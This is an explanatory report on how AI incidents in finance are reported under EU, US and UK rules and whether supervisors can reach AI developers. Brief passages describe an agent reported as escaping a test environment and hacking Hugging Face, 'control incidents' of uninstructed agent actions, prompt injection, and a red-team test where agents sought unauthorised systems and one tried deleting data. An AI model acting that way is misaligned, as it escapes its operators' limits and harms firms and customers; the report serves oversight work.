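# Reporting AI incidents in the financial sector, and what AI developers tell financial regulators

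## What counts as an AI incident in finance, and why does the developer matter?

An AI incident is an event in which the failure, misuse or uninstructed action of an AI system causes harm or disruption. In finance, this could be a loan refused in error, a stolen customer file or a payment system that stops working. Financial firms (banks, insurers, asset managers, payment companies, exchanges and clearing houses) already have to report serious technology failures to the authorities that supervise them. AI developers, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train and supply the models, mostly do not have to, though they often know things about a model that no bank could find out by itself.

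The relevant authorities are central banks, financial supervisors, securities regulators and finance ministries. Their powers are mostly national, but banks and markets operate across borders, so the authorities coordinate through the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The G20 group of large economies created the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The FSB (2026) says it brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, with a secretariat in Basel and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, as chair. It publishes non-binding reports and recommendations. A national authority has to turn these into rules before any bank must follow them, and the FSB cannot give orders to an AI developer.

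### From the developer to the customer

Suppose a customer of a mid-sized bank asks the chatbot on the bank's website why a payment has not arrived. The bank probably bought the chatbot from a software vendor, which built it on an AI developer's model. That model runs in a cloud company's data centres, on chips from another supplier. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides this supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, trained models, and the applications people use. Some companies operate in several layers. Google, for example, trains models and also rents out the cloud infrastructure that models run on.

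Financial supervision weakens along the supply chain from the bank to the AI developer. A bank has at least one supervisor and often several. The Federal Reserve supervises banks in the United States, and the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England oversees the soundness of banks, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers. Financial authorities usually reach software vendors and cloud companies through the bank, which they expect to vet its suppliers and to include rights of access and audit in its contracts. Some jurisdictions also designate certain suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. But no financial authority supervises an AI developer merely because banks use its model. Other public bodies, such as a cyber security agency or the enforcer of an AI law, may have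 authority over the developer, but they are not responsible for supervising finance.

Financial authorities care about the companies at the far end of this chain because there are so few of them. The FSB found that specialised chips were the most concentrated layer, that cloud computing was also concentrated in a few global companies, and that models, which cost a great deal upfront to train, were tending the same way. Few financial firms could build such a model themselves. If a supplier fails, a bank therefore has few alternatives, and its competitors may be looking for the same substitute at the same time. Firms that rely on similar models may also trade alike, which makes a market fall steeper. And an attacker who finds a flaw in software shared by hundreds of firms can target all of them. Bailey emphasised this last danger in a letter to the G20's finance ministers in August 2026. As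 the FSB (2026) summarised it, frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) may alter "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across the whole system.

It is less clear how much of this has already happened. In October 2025 the FSB saw only limited use of generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, in the critical functions of financial firms. According to the consultation draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), adoption appears to have accelerated since 2024, though unevenly, and banks remain cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. A model outage that stops a large part of the banking system is therefore mostly a future risk. But attackers can use AI in a cyberattack on a bank that has not adopted it.

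### Three kinds of incident

The simplest kind of incident is the failure of a model that a firm uses. A model can give a convincing but false answer, or do badly in market conditions unlike those in its training data. It can also get worse after an update. For example, a bank's chatbot might start quoting the wrong overdraft fee the day after the vendor switches to a newer model. The FSB warns that restoring the old version is sometimes difficult or impossible.

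In the second kind, someone uses a model to attack the firm. In October 2026, the US security company CrowdStrike said a person in China had likely used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a hack on South Korean banks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). In a case like this, the tool may do exactly what its user wants, without any malfunction.

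The third kind of incident involves an agent acting without instruction. An agent is a system that uses a model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, with little human supervision. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) lists this among the reasons policymakers are concerned. US federal guidance of October 2026 calls this kind of event a control incident. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected.

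Whether an event is an attack or a control incident depends on who directed the AI agent, which can be hard to establish afterwards. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Under the federal guidance, what the agent then does at the attacker's direction is not a control incident. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that testers could manipulate them into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The case belongs with attacks because the testers had steered the agents, but the logs might have looked much the same if an agent had done these things unprompted.

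The kind of incident also determines whether the firm has any relationship with the developer. If a bank's own chatbot fails, the bank can call its vendor, and the vendor can call the developer. But if intruders use Claude Code to attack a bank, the bank may have no contract with Anthropic to invoke, and it may not know which model the intruders used, or that they used one at all.

### Four kinds of information

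"Telling the supervisor about AI" can mean passing on any of four kinds of information, which reach different people at different times. Suppose the same mid-sized bank uses an AI agent to repair failed payments.

An AI incident has already caused damage, as when a bank's AI agent sends three thousand payments twice and overdraws customers' accounts. The bank or its customers notice this kind of error first. If an attacker uses a developer's online AI service, however, the developer's records may show preparations for the attack before the bank sees the intrusion. The developer sees nothing if the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters are public and which anyone can run on their own machines.

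A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, the agent prepares the same three thousand duplicates, but a cap on daily transfers stops the batch. No customer notices, and only the people who run the cap know about it unless some rule or habit makes them tell others. In its June 2026 draft, the FSB wanted firms to share near-misses as well as incidents through secure channels such as Information Sharing and Analysis Centres, where firms in one industry warn each other about threats.

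A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use and that perhaps nobody has used yet, for example a flaw in a file-transfer program that the bank runs along with two hundred others. Whoever finds the flaw knows first. That used to mean a security researcher, the software's maker or a criminal. It can now be an AI developer trying out its own model, since some advanced models can find and exploit such flaws autonomously. The bank often hears of the flaw only when the maker issues a repair, and by then attackers can study the repair too. (The life insurer's test turned up a vulnerability in this sense. Had the agent gone for the files in live operation and found them locked, that would have been a near-miss.)

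Capability information is what a developer knows about what a model can do, from its own tests and those of outsiders. Suppose tests show that an unreleased model can break into the type of software banks use to move payments, without expert help. Nobody has been harmed, and the finding need not identify a particular flaw at any bank. Yet a supervisor who knew of it might well tell banks to install software fixes faster. The developer knows about the capability before release, but a bank without special access may first learn of it on release day from the model card, the developer's document describing the model's uses, test results and limits.

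So the earliest information is about what an AI system can do, and the developer has it first. Requiring banks to report incidents produces information only after something has gone wrong.

### The regulatory perimeter

The regulatory perimeter separates the companies a financial authority can give orders to, such as banks, from those it cannot. AI developers are usually outside it.

In October 2026 Anand and colleagues reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI models. The questions included whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank can answer the question about cyber defence largely from its own records. The question about Chinese technology is harder if a product the bank bought for another purpose contains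 a model the bank does not know about. Whether a bank can control an autonomous system depends partly on how the developer trained and tested the model, and the bank cannot inspect that training or testing.

In a case study in the FSB's draft, large, internationally active banks described having limited information about the training data and model details of their suppliers' AI, and about what vendors do with the banks' own data. The banks are still accountable for the results. The FSB adds that suppliers may change the underlying model without adequate notice. A supervisor's question may therefore pass from the bank to the vendor and then to the developer, which does not have to answer unless a contract or some other law requires it to.

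A bank in this position can test the model more heavily before use, limit it to low-risk tasks, require human approval for certain actions, or ask for a warranty. The FSB calls such measures "sub-optimal" but useful, and says that a firm that cannot reduce the risk enough may decide not to use the model. This advice is reasonable for models that fail, but it does little for a bank facing an attacker who uses the same model, because the attacker can use it whether or not the bank does.

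Some rules already reach AI developers outside the perimeter of financial regulation. Besides the power to designate critical suppliers, some jurisdictions have rules that require developers to tell the organisations using their models about the models' capabilities and limitations, and in some cases AI suppliers have to report incidents. There is also a case for leaving the perimeter roughly where it is. Developers sell to hospitals, retailers and governments as well as banks. If every sector's regulator could demand answers directly, developers would face the same questions many times over, often from people with no particular skill in judging models. The practical question is then how financial regulators could get information from developers who remain outside the perimeter.

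### Routes to the supervisor

There are four main routes.

- Firm to supervisor. A bank reports what happened to it under the rules it already lives with. This works best for incidents that the bank can see. Even then the AI part can get lost: the FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and found that many collect data on cyber incidents in general, and that AI-specific events can be hard to pick out of such broad collections.

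- Developer to firm to supervisor. The developer tells its customers, through contracts, model cards or notices of changes, and the firm passes on what matters. Any software vendor in between has to pass it on as well. The FSB notes that model cards are generally not written with finance in mind. They may describe how a developer built a model without explaining how a bank can safely connect it to its own systems. Firms that are not customers may get nothing by this route.

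- Developer to an AI agency and on to the supervisor. A public body with technical staff receives the developer's report and forwards what concerns finance. The US guidance on control incidents sets up channels of this sort for incidents and near-misses, leading to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. None of the three is a financial authority, so everything depends on the forwarding. Elsewhere there may be no suitable agency to start from. Bailey wrote in August that many jurisdictions lack protocols for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

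- Developer directly to the supervisor. Nobody stands in between to delay or thin out the message, and it can arrive before a product is on sale, which makes this the natural route for capability information. The briefings on Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 are an example. Where the developer is outside the perimeter, though, it generally decides for itself whether to speak, to which authority, and how much to tell.

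## What must a bank report when an AI system fails or is used against it?

A bank must report a serious technology failure to its supervisor whether or not AI was involved. The rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom cover AI only by implication, by treating a model like any other software. The duty to report depends mostly on how badly the failure disrupted the bank's services.

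Suppose a bank based in the Netherlands also serves customers in Belgium and owns a smaller bank in the United States. Both banks use an AI agent, bought from a software vendor, to screen outgoing payments for fraud. At 15:00 Dutch time on Tuesday 1 December 2026, the vendor switches the agent to an updated version of the AI developer's model. The agent starts treating ordinary payments as suspicious and blocks 120,000 customers from paying anyone: 95,000 in the Netherlands, 10,000 in Belgium and 15,000 in the United States. Three hours later, the vendor restores the old version and payments resume.

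### The European Union: major incidents under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to about 20 types of financial firm, from banks to crowdfunding platforms. A firm must report every major incident to its national supervisor. The national supervisor passes reports from the largest euro-area banks on to the European Central Bank.

DORA's general definition of an incident refers to events that compromise the security of computer systems, so it is not entirely clear whether it covers a model that runs normally but produces bad decisions. This hardly matters when payments are affected, because banks must also report major operational payment incidents, whatever the cause.

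The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines a "major" incident. The incident must affect a critical service, which includes any service that needs a financial licence, such as payments, and it must normally also meet at least two of six thresholds. The Dutch bank has 1.5 million payment customers, and its figures exclude the 15,000 Americans, who are customers of a separate company.

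| Criterion | Main thresholds | The Dutch bank | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of the service's clients | 105,000 clients, or 7% | Yes |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime in systems supporting critical functions | 3 hours' downtime | Yes |
| Geography | Impact in two or more member states | Netherlands and Belgium | Yes |
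| Cost | More than €100,000 | €115,000, estimated a week later | Yes |
| Reputation | Media coverage or repeated complaints, among others | A story in a national newspaper | Yes |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the business, or a break-in that may lead to data losses | None found | No |

The bank can establish the first three on the same afternoon, so it does not have to wait until it knows the cost. If the blocked payments form a queue that clears only at 20:00, the bank must count five hours of downtime instead of three. The €115,000 can include compensation, overtime and outside advisers, but not the cost of improving the system afterwards.

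The test for an attack is simpler. If an intruder gains access to the bank's systems and that access may lead to data losses, the incident is automatically major, however few customers it affects. A bank therefore has to report a hack carried out with the help of an AI agent on less evidence of harm than a failure of its own agent.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. Suppose the Dutch bank notices the problem at 15:20 and classifies it as major at 17:30.

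- The initial notification is due within four hours of classification, so by 21:30 on Tuesday. There is also an outer limit of 24 hours after the bank became aware of the incident. A bank that needs longer than that to classify an incident still has four hours once it has done so. The notification describes the incident, the thresholds it met, the countries affected and, if known, where it originated.
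- The intermediate report is due 72 hours after the bank submits the initial one, even if nothing has changed. If the bank filed at 21:00 on Tuesday, it has until 21:00 on Friday 4 December. This report contains the details of the disruption and the temporary measures the bank took.
- The final report is due one month after the latest intermediate report, here 4 January 2027. It must give the root causes, the permanent solution and the costs.

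Some firms are allowed to wait until noon on the next working day when a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday. Banks, clearing houses and trading venues get this extra time only for the final report. A bank that cannot meet a deadline must tell the supervisor beforehand and explain why.

### What the bank cannot fill in

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) sets out the reporting form, which has 76 fields, none of them for AI. In the final report, a bank identifies the root cause from 28 detailed categories. The Dutch bank could fairly tick "software performance", "third-party failures" or both, but neither would help a supervisor who later searched the reports for incidents involving AI. The list of attackers' techniques includes phishing, ransomware and supply-chain attacks but has no option for AI, so a bank that suspects its attacker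 used a model has to say so in free text.

The bank can fill in most of the form. It knows when the payments stopped, how many customers called, and which vendor it pays. If the incident originated with a third party, the bank must name that party, and it will probably name the vendor. The bank must also give the version of the affected software "where available", but it may know the version of the vendor's product without knowing which model runs inside it.

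The final report is harder because the bank has to describe the sequence of events and all the underlying reasons. It can report that the agent blocked one payment in 500 before the update and one in 15 afterwards, but not why the new model judged the same kinds of payment differently or whether the developer had seen this in testing. The vendor may not know either. The bank must also describe how it will prevent a recurrence, but going back to the old model is a permanent solution only if the developer keeps it available.

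The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms, told the FSB, in response to its consultation on sound practices, that more than half of the firms in its 2026 survey could not validate outside suppliers' models as thoroughly as their own. Most had limited insight into how suppliers update or retrain their models. The IIF also says that suppliers increasingly add AI functions to existing products without telling customers first. Its members have an interest in shifting responsibility to suppliers, but the large banks in the FSB's case study described similar difficulties.

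So the bank has a legal deadline for an explanation that someone else holds, and usually only a contract with which to obtain it.

### The United States: 36 hours

In November 2021, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency adopted a joint rule on computer-security incidents. Under the rule, a bank must notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that a "notification incident" has occurred.

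An incident fits that term only if it causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it, and has materially disrupted the bank or is reasonably likely to. Disruption counts if it stops the bank from serving a material portion of its customers, affects a business line whose failure would cost the bank material revenue, profit or value, or threatens the financial stability of the United States. Unlike DORA, the rule has no numerical thresholds.

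The American bank in the example has 60,000 customers, and the agent blocked a quarter of them between 9:00 and noon, New York time. A quarter is plausibly a material portion, and the agencies' examples of notification incidents include a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages. But they also include an attack that keeps customers out of their accounts for more than four hours, and this fault lasted only three. The bank might also argue that its systems stayed available and the agent merely made poor decisions. The rule does not settle that question, though the argument is weak because 15,000 people could not use the payment service.

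If the bank decides at 13:00 on Tuesday that it must notify, it has 36 hours, until 1:00 on Thursday. If it concludes that the disruption was not material, the 36-hour period never starts. The parent bank in the Netherlands does not have this discretion over the same fault.

The bank can notify the agency by email or telephone. The agencies wanted an early warning and did not require a set form, later reports or an analysis of causes. The bank therefore does not have to fill in the fields that it could not complete under DORA. The rule also does not require the bank to mention that a model was involved, although an examiner may well ask.

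The rule also covers fewer attacks than DORA. If an intruder uses an AI agent to copy customer files without disrupting anything, the attack may not count as a notification incident. Under separate guidance from 2005, however, banks should tell their regulator about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information.

### The United Kingdom: new rules from March 2027

British banks currently report under broad duties. They must tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know about. They must also notify it immediately of matters that could stop them providing adequate services and could seriously harm customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has similar rules. If the faulty agent had also blocked 100,000 people in Britain on 1 December, their bank would have had to report it, but no general threshold would have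 set exactly when.

A more detailed system is due to start on 18 March 2027. The draft that the authorities published for consultation in December 2024 defines an operational incident as an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a service to outside users or harms their data. A firm would report an incident if it threatened intolerable harm to consumers, or if it threatened the firm's safety and soundness or the stability or integrity of the financial system and its markets. As in the United States, reporting would depend on judgement rather than a set number of customers affected.

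The sequence of reports resembles DORA's. The authorities expected an initial report within about 24 hours of the firm deciding that an incident met a threshold, updates when something significant changed, and a final report within 30 working days of the incident's resolution. Under the third-party proposals, firms would notify the authorities of important supplier arrangements and submit a register of them each year. If a bank's payment screening depends on an AI vendor, the authorities could learn this from the register before an incident. Whether the register also identifies the developer behind the vendor depends on how far the bank can trace its supply chain.

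### One portal and one format

A bank with customers in several countries may have to report the same fault to several authorities, in different formats and on different schedules. Two projects are meant to reduce this work.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A firm would file once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the platform would pass the report to every authority entitled to it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this "report once, share many". DORA's major-incident reports would go through the platform, according to *Digital Omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

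Germany entered a formal reservation on the proposal while it finished its assessment, and said that it shared a position on the entry point with France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). Market participants warned that a portal would not necessarily simplify financial firms' obligations, according to Risk.net's *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*. When negotiators agreed on the package's changes to the AI Act in May 2026, Parliament was still working on the other proposals, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. A portal would change where the Dutch bank files its report, but would not give the bank more information about the model.

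The second project, the Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), is a common international template for reports on operational incidents, including cyber incidents. It standardises the names, definitions and formats of 87 items of information, 39 of which authorities can leave out. The template comes in one version for people and another for computers. Like the FSB's other publications, FIRE is not binding, and it does not set which incidents a firm must report or how soon.

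FIRE separates the type of incident from its cause. The Dutch bank would give the type as a business disruption and then choose among 27 detailed causes, which range from human error to ransomware but do not include AI. The nearest are poor design or testing, inadequate control of changes, and an operational failure at an outside supplier. The bank must also classify the origin of the incident. The AI developer, which supplies the bank's supplier, would fall under "fourth (or greater) party", but giving its name is optional.

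An authority that added its own field for AI would lose full alignment with FIRE, because full alignment rules out extra items. But FIRE lets authorities issue guidance on what firms should write in the free-text fields, so a supervisor could ask every bank to state in the description whether an AI system was involved, and which one. This would take banks very little effort and would make AI events easier to find among the other reports. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review how FIRE is working, which would be a good time to add an AI field to FIRE itself.

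### What escapes the rules

The largest reporting gap is for faults that many firms share. Suppose a vendor sells the same payment-screening agent to 40 banks, each with 600,000 customers in a single EU country. A faulty update blocks 30,000 customers at each bank for 90 minutes, or 1.2 million in total, and costs each bank €60,000. Even if newspapers cover the incident at every bank, each bank meets only DORA's threshold for reputation. One threshold is not enough to require a report, so none of the banks has to file one.

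Under DORA, most firms must report two or more incidents as one major incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent cause and together reach the thresholds. There is no equivalent rule for incidents at many banks that share one cause. A supplier may sometimes file a joint report for several firms, but only if each firm has already classified the incident as major and all of them are in the same country and under the same supervisor. The largest banks must still report individually.

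The first version of FIRE does not include reports that an authority requests from many firms to understand a sector-wide incident, although its designers considered them. An authority would also need to know that something was wrong before it could request such reports. The vendor would probably see the pattern first, because it would receive 40 sets of complaints. The developer might see it too, if other vendors' customers had the same problem.

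Gradual errors may go unreported because the bank never notices them. Suppose a bank's lending model gets slightly worse after an update and wrongly refuses 50 applicants a week. After a year it has refused 2,600 people, and at €200 of lost profit per loan the bank has lost €520,000. Under DORA, lost revenue counts towards the cost threshold, and the error has lasted far longer than 24 hours. This could therefore be a major incident, provided that bad decisions by a working model count as an incident at all. But the reporting deadlines start to run only when the bank notices the error, and it may never do so, because no customer is locked out and no alarm goes off. Even if the bank did notice, the American rule would probably not apply, because the bank could still serve its customers in the ordinary way.

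Biased decisions are even harder to fit into these rules. If the lending model refuses applicants from one district more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another, the system is still available, and its data may be accurate and secure. The bank may be breaking discrimination law, and a supervisor may discover this through complaints or an inspection, but incident rules that focus on disruption and data security give the bank little reason to file a report. The FCA's broad duty of disclosure covers such cases better, since a regulator would reasonably expect to hear about a bank treating thousands of customers unfairly.

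Banks mostly do not report near-misses to regulators. In FIRE, an operational incident must have had an adverse impact, so if a bank's AI agent tries to pay three thousand people twice and a transfer cap stops the duplicate payments, the event does not count. DORA allows firms to report significant cyber threats voluntarily, on a shorter form. A threat qualifies if it is highly probable, could affect critical functions or other parties, and could meet certain thresholds for a major incident. The assessment includes attackers' abilities and intentions, so the form is poorly suited to near-misses caused by the bank's own agent.

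Lower thresholds would bring more of these events to supervisors, but the IIF, an industry group, told the FSB that it opposes any future duty to report AI-related vulnerabilities. It argued that a collection of unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to an attacker, and that AI may find flaws faster than firms and authorities can deal with the reports. This argument is persuasive for open vulnerabilities, but much less so for a near-miss whose cause the bank has already fixed. Reporting such a near-miss gives an attacker little to use and may warn the other 39 banks that run the same agent.

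## Can financial supervisors demand reports from AI developers?

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, financial authorities can demand information directly from a supplier, but only after an official body has designated it as critical to the financial system. By early December 2026, neither had designated a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. US regulators can examine any company that performs certain services for a bank, without designating it first. But the 1962 law that gives them this power does not specify whether running an AI model is such a service.

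### The European Union: critical providers under DORA

DORA, the law under which the Dutch bank had to report its blocked payments, also lets the European Banking Authority and its EU counterparts for insurance and for securities markets (ESMA) oversee some suppliers directly. DORA covers outside companies that supply services such as cloud computing, software or data analytics, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* A developer that runs a model for banks over the internet fits this description, but the three authorities oversee only the providers they have designated as critical.

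A provider has to meet all of the criteria together, as Reed Smith's *DORA designation and oversight of critical third party service providers* explains. There are four:

- A large-scale failure at the provider would have a systemic impact on the stability, continuity or quality of financial services.
- The financial firms that rely on it are themselves important to the system.
- Firms rely on it for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors.
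- Firms would find it hard to replace.

The third criterion could bring in a developer that has no banks as customers. Suppose 200 banks buy payment screening from 15 vendors, and all 15 vendors use the same developer's model. The 200 banks then depend on a developer with which they have no contract. The authorities might not notice this, because they start from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. Firms should include important subcontractors, but a bank cannot list a developer that its vendor has never named.

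Each critical provider has a lead overseer, one of the three authorities, which can request information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a developer with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the maximum penalty would be €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months.

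The overseer's recommendations are not binding. The provider has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't. The overseer can make a refusal public, and as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service. DORA gives banks a timetable for reporting incidents, but gives providers none for reporting to the overseer. The overseer checks whether the provider promptly tells its financial customers about serious incidents, and can ask for the details.

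The latest list dates from 18 November 2025 and has 19 companies:

- **Cloud and software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP.
- **Consulting and outsourcing:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services.
- **Data centres and telecoms:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion and Orange.
- **Financial data and technology:** Bloomberg, FIS and the data business of the London Stock Exchange Group.

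At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. Providers outside the list can already apply for designation, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

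### The United Kingdom: critical third parties

In the UK, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, may designate a supplier as critical only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* calls this test narrow. The process usually begins with a regulator's recommendation and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

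The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a company only once the Treasury has designated it. The first four companies came under the regime on 13 July 2026: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's UK company. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. The government expects the total to stay small, although the law sets no limit.

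The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee these companies and can gather information, investigate, and make and enforce rules. Unlike DORA, the UK rules require the supplier itself to report incidents. An incident qualifies if it seriously disrupts a service on which the financial system depends, or if it may seriously harm the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of financial firms' data and other assets. The supplier must send the regulators and the affected firms an initial report as soon as practicable, updates when something significant changes, and a final report on the causes and remedies.

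If the developer behind the faulty payment agent were on the UK list and regulators treated its model as a systemic service, its final report after a serious disruption would have to explain what had gone wrong with the update. British banks would then receive the information that the Dutch bank had to extract from its vendor. Listed suppliers must also tell the regulators anything about themselves that the regulators would reasonably expect to know, a duty broad enough to cover some near-misses.

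### The United States: the Bank Service Company Act

The Bank Service Company Act lets federal regulators examine certain services that a bank outsources as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. The act covers routine tasks such as sorting cheques and calculating interest, as well as "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". It also covers other non-deposit services that the Federal Reserve allows banks' parent companies to perform, including processing financial data.

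Neither the act nor the 2021 rule on computer-security incidents mentions AI models, so whether a model reached through an interface qualifies depends on what it does for the bank. If the bank sends payment records to a developer's model and gets back a fraud score for each, the developer is processing financial data, and the service very probably qualifies. If the bank's programmers use the same model to write code for a website, the argument is much weaker. If the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer performs no service.

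It is less clear whether the act covers a developer that supplies a bank only through a vendor. The vendor that screens payments for the American bank performs a covered service, but the developer performs its service for the vendor. The act applies to services that a bank causes others to perform for it "by contract or otherwise". A regulator could argue that this includes the developer's service, and the developer could reply that it never agreed to work for a bank.

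The 2021 rule that gives banks 36 hours to notify their regulator also requires companies that perform covered services to notify each affected bank. A company must do so as soon as possible once it determines that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted or degraded those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. The faulty agent blocked payments for only three hours, so the vendor did not have to notify the American bank unless it had reason to expect a disruption of at least four hours. If the repair had taken five hours, the vendor would have had to notify the bank, assuming that bad decisions by a working model count as a computer-security incident.

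Even then, the notice goes to the bank, which decides whether the problem is serious enough to report, so the regulator may never hear of it. The vendor does not have to explain the cause. Regulators can ask about it when they examine the vendor, but they generally choose which vendors to examine, and they publish no list of critical ones comparable to those in Europe. The questions about advanced AI that Anand and colleagues reported in October 2026 went to banks, although the act arguably allows regulators to examine some AI developers too.

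### When a cloud company hosts the model

Supervisors can oversee AI developers' products to some extent through the cloud companies on both lists. Banks can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI's models through Microsoft's. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that authorities may be able to monitor suppliers further down the chain by examining how the designated companies manage their subcontractors.

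If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, the overseer could ask Amazon how it keeps the service running, who can see the bank's data and how it introduces new model versions. Amazon would also know when the service was down. But Anthropic trained the model, so Amazon probably could not explain why a new version treats ordinary payments as suspicious. If the bank buys access directly from Anthropic, Amazon may only be renting computers to Anthropic, and would have no particular reason to know that the bank had a problem.

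Google, Amazon and Microsoft all train their own models, which makes it easier for an overseer to reach the people who built them. But financial oversight applies only to the systemic services that a company provides to the financial sector, according to the UK government's July press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Google's Gemini models are therefore covered only where they are part of such a service.

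### Notification clauses in contracts

Where no authority can demand a report, the bank must rely on its contract with the supplier. DORA requires some terms even in contracts with suppliers that no authority has designated. Every technology supplier must agree to help the bank during an incident, either free of charge or at a price set in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also agree to report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. Such a supplier must also agree to give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit.

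These requirements strengthen the bank's position because a developer that refuses them cannot lawfully supply a European bank's payment screening. EU data protection law also helps by requiring a developer that processes customers' personal data on a bank's behalf to tell the bank about a data breach without undue delay.

Beyond what the law requires, the terms of a bank's contract with an AI developer depend on bargaining power. A global bank that spends €50 million a year on a model can probably negotiate advance notice of changes and a named contact for incidents, but a small bank that spends €50,000 will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. These contracts are rarely public, so there is little evidence of how often banks get more than the legal minimum.

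A useful clause would require notice of faults and model changes as well as outages, identify the exact version of the model, and oblige the vendor to obtain the same promises from the developer. Time limits also add up. If the developer has 24 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor has 24 hours to tell the bank, the bank may first hear of a hidden fault after two days. The bank may then take most of another day to classify the incident and notify its supervisor, so the supervisor could learn of the fault nearly three days late without anyone breaking a contract or a rule.

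Contracts also do nothing for banks that are not the developer's customers, even if an attacker uses its model against them.

### Should authorities designate AI developers?

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers most important to finance. The committee was concerned that banks depended on a few technology companies and that the government had left its new powers over such companies unused for a year. The Treasury has since designated the main cloud providers, but not the specialist AI developers.

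Some evidence supports the Committee's concern. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Outside suppliers of all kinds caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under DORA (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). These figures show that financial firms depend on outside AI and that suppliers fail, but not that an AI developer has yet caused a serious disruption across many banks.

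Designation would also help when one update causes faults at many banks and each fault is too small to report, because the developer could report them together. This works only if the rules count the faults' combined effect, as the UK definition appears to do.

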